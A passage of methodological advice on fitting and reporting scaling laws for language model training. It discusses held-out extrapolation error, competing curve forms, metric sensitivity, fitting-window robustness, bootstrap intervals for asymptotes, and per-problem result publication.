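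Researchers should report held-out errors separately for each benchmark and model size. In a pre-training example from *Skaling* (2026), several laws predict the loss of 112 high-compute runs from runs that used less compute. The widely used Chinchilla law, which predicts loss from model size and the amount of data, had an average error of about 2.3%, but its error was 3.5% for models trained with a near-optimal ratio of data to size, the ones a developer would most want to build. The direction of extrapolation also matters. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) holds out the runs with the most compute in one test and those with the most data in another. In post-training, a law that accurately forecasts the rest of a run may still fail on a larger model, so a developer who plans to scale up the model should hold out the largest one.

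Fitting at least two forms shows whether the data determine the shape of the curve. If a log-sigmoid and a log-linear fit both pass the held-out test but give different forecasts for the planned run, the researcher should report both. If a run is too short to distinguish between the forms, reporting a local slope is safer than reporting a ceiling, as Shen and colleagues did for most of their runs.

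Refitting the same checkpoints under a second metric can show that a trend comes from the scoring. The second metric could be partial credit or pass@k for a benchmark, or a different judge's scores of the stored answers for a win rate. A plateau that appears under only one metric is weak evidence that the policy has stopped improving.

To check whether a forecast depends on a few influential points, a researcher can vary the fitting window by dropping the earliest checkpoints, then the latest, and refitting each time. Krajewski and colleagues varied the window by moving the boundary between fitted and held-out runs. On most benchmarks, their two-parameter law kept a fairly low error at every boundary they tried. The broken power law was less consistent.

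A wide interval for the asymptote shows that the data don't determine the ceiling well. One way to calculate the interval is to resample the benchmark's problems with replacement, refit the curve to their results, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each problem must keep its results from every checkpoint, so that the new curves preserve the correlation between neighbouring points. The middle 95% of the fitted asymptotes form the interval. It reflects the choice of problems and part of the sampling noise, but not the differences between training seeds, which require separate fits to repeated runs. If many of the fits end at the upper limit of 1, the data support at most a lower bound on the asymptote, and the researcher should say so instead of giving a single value.

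Finally, publishing the result of every attempt at every problem lets readers see when a conclusion depends on a handful of problems, as with the changes in Qwen's AIME coverage. The records also let others recompute the fit under another metric, correct for groups of related problems and compare runs problem by problem. Wang recommends including several answers per problem and shows the benefit on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. If readers have only average scores based on one answer per problem, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. With several answers per problem and a problem-by-problem comparison, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.
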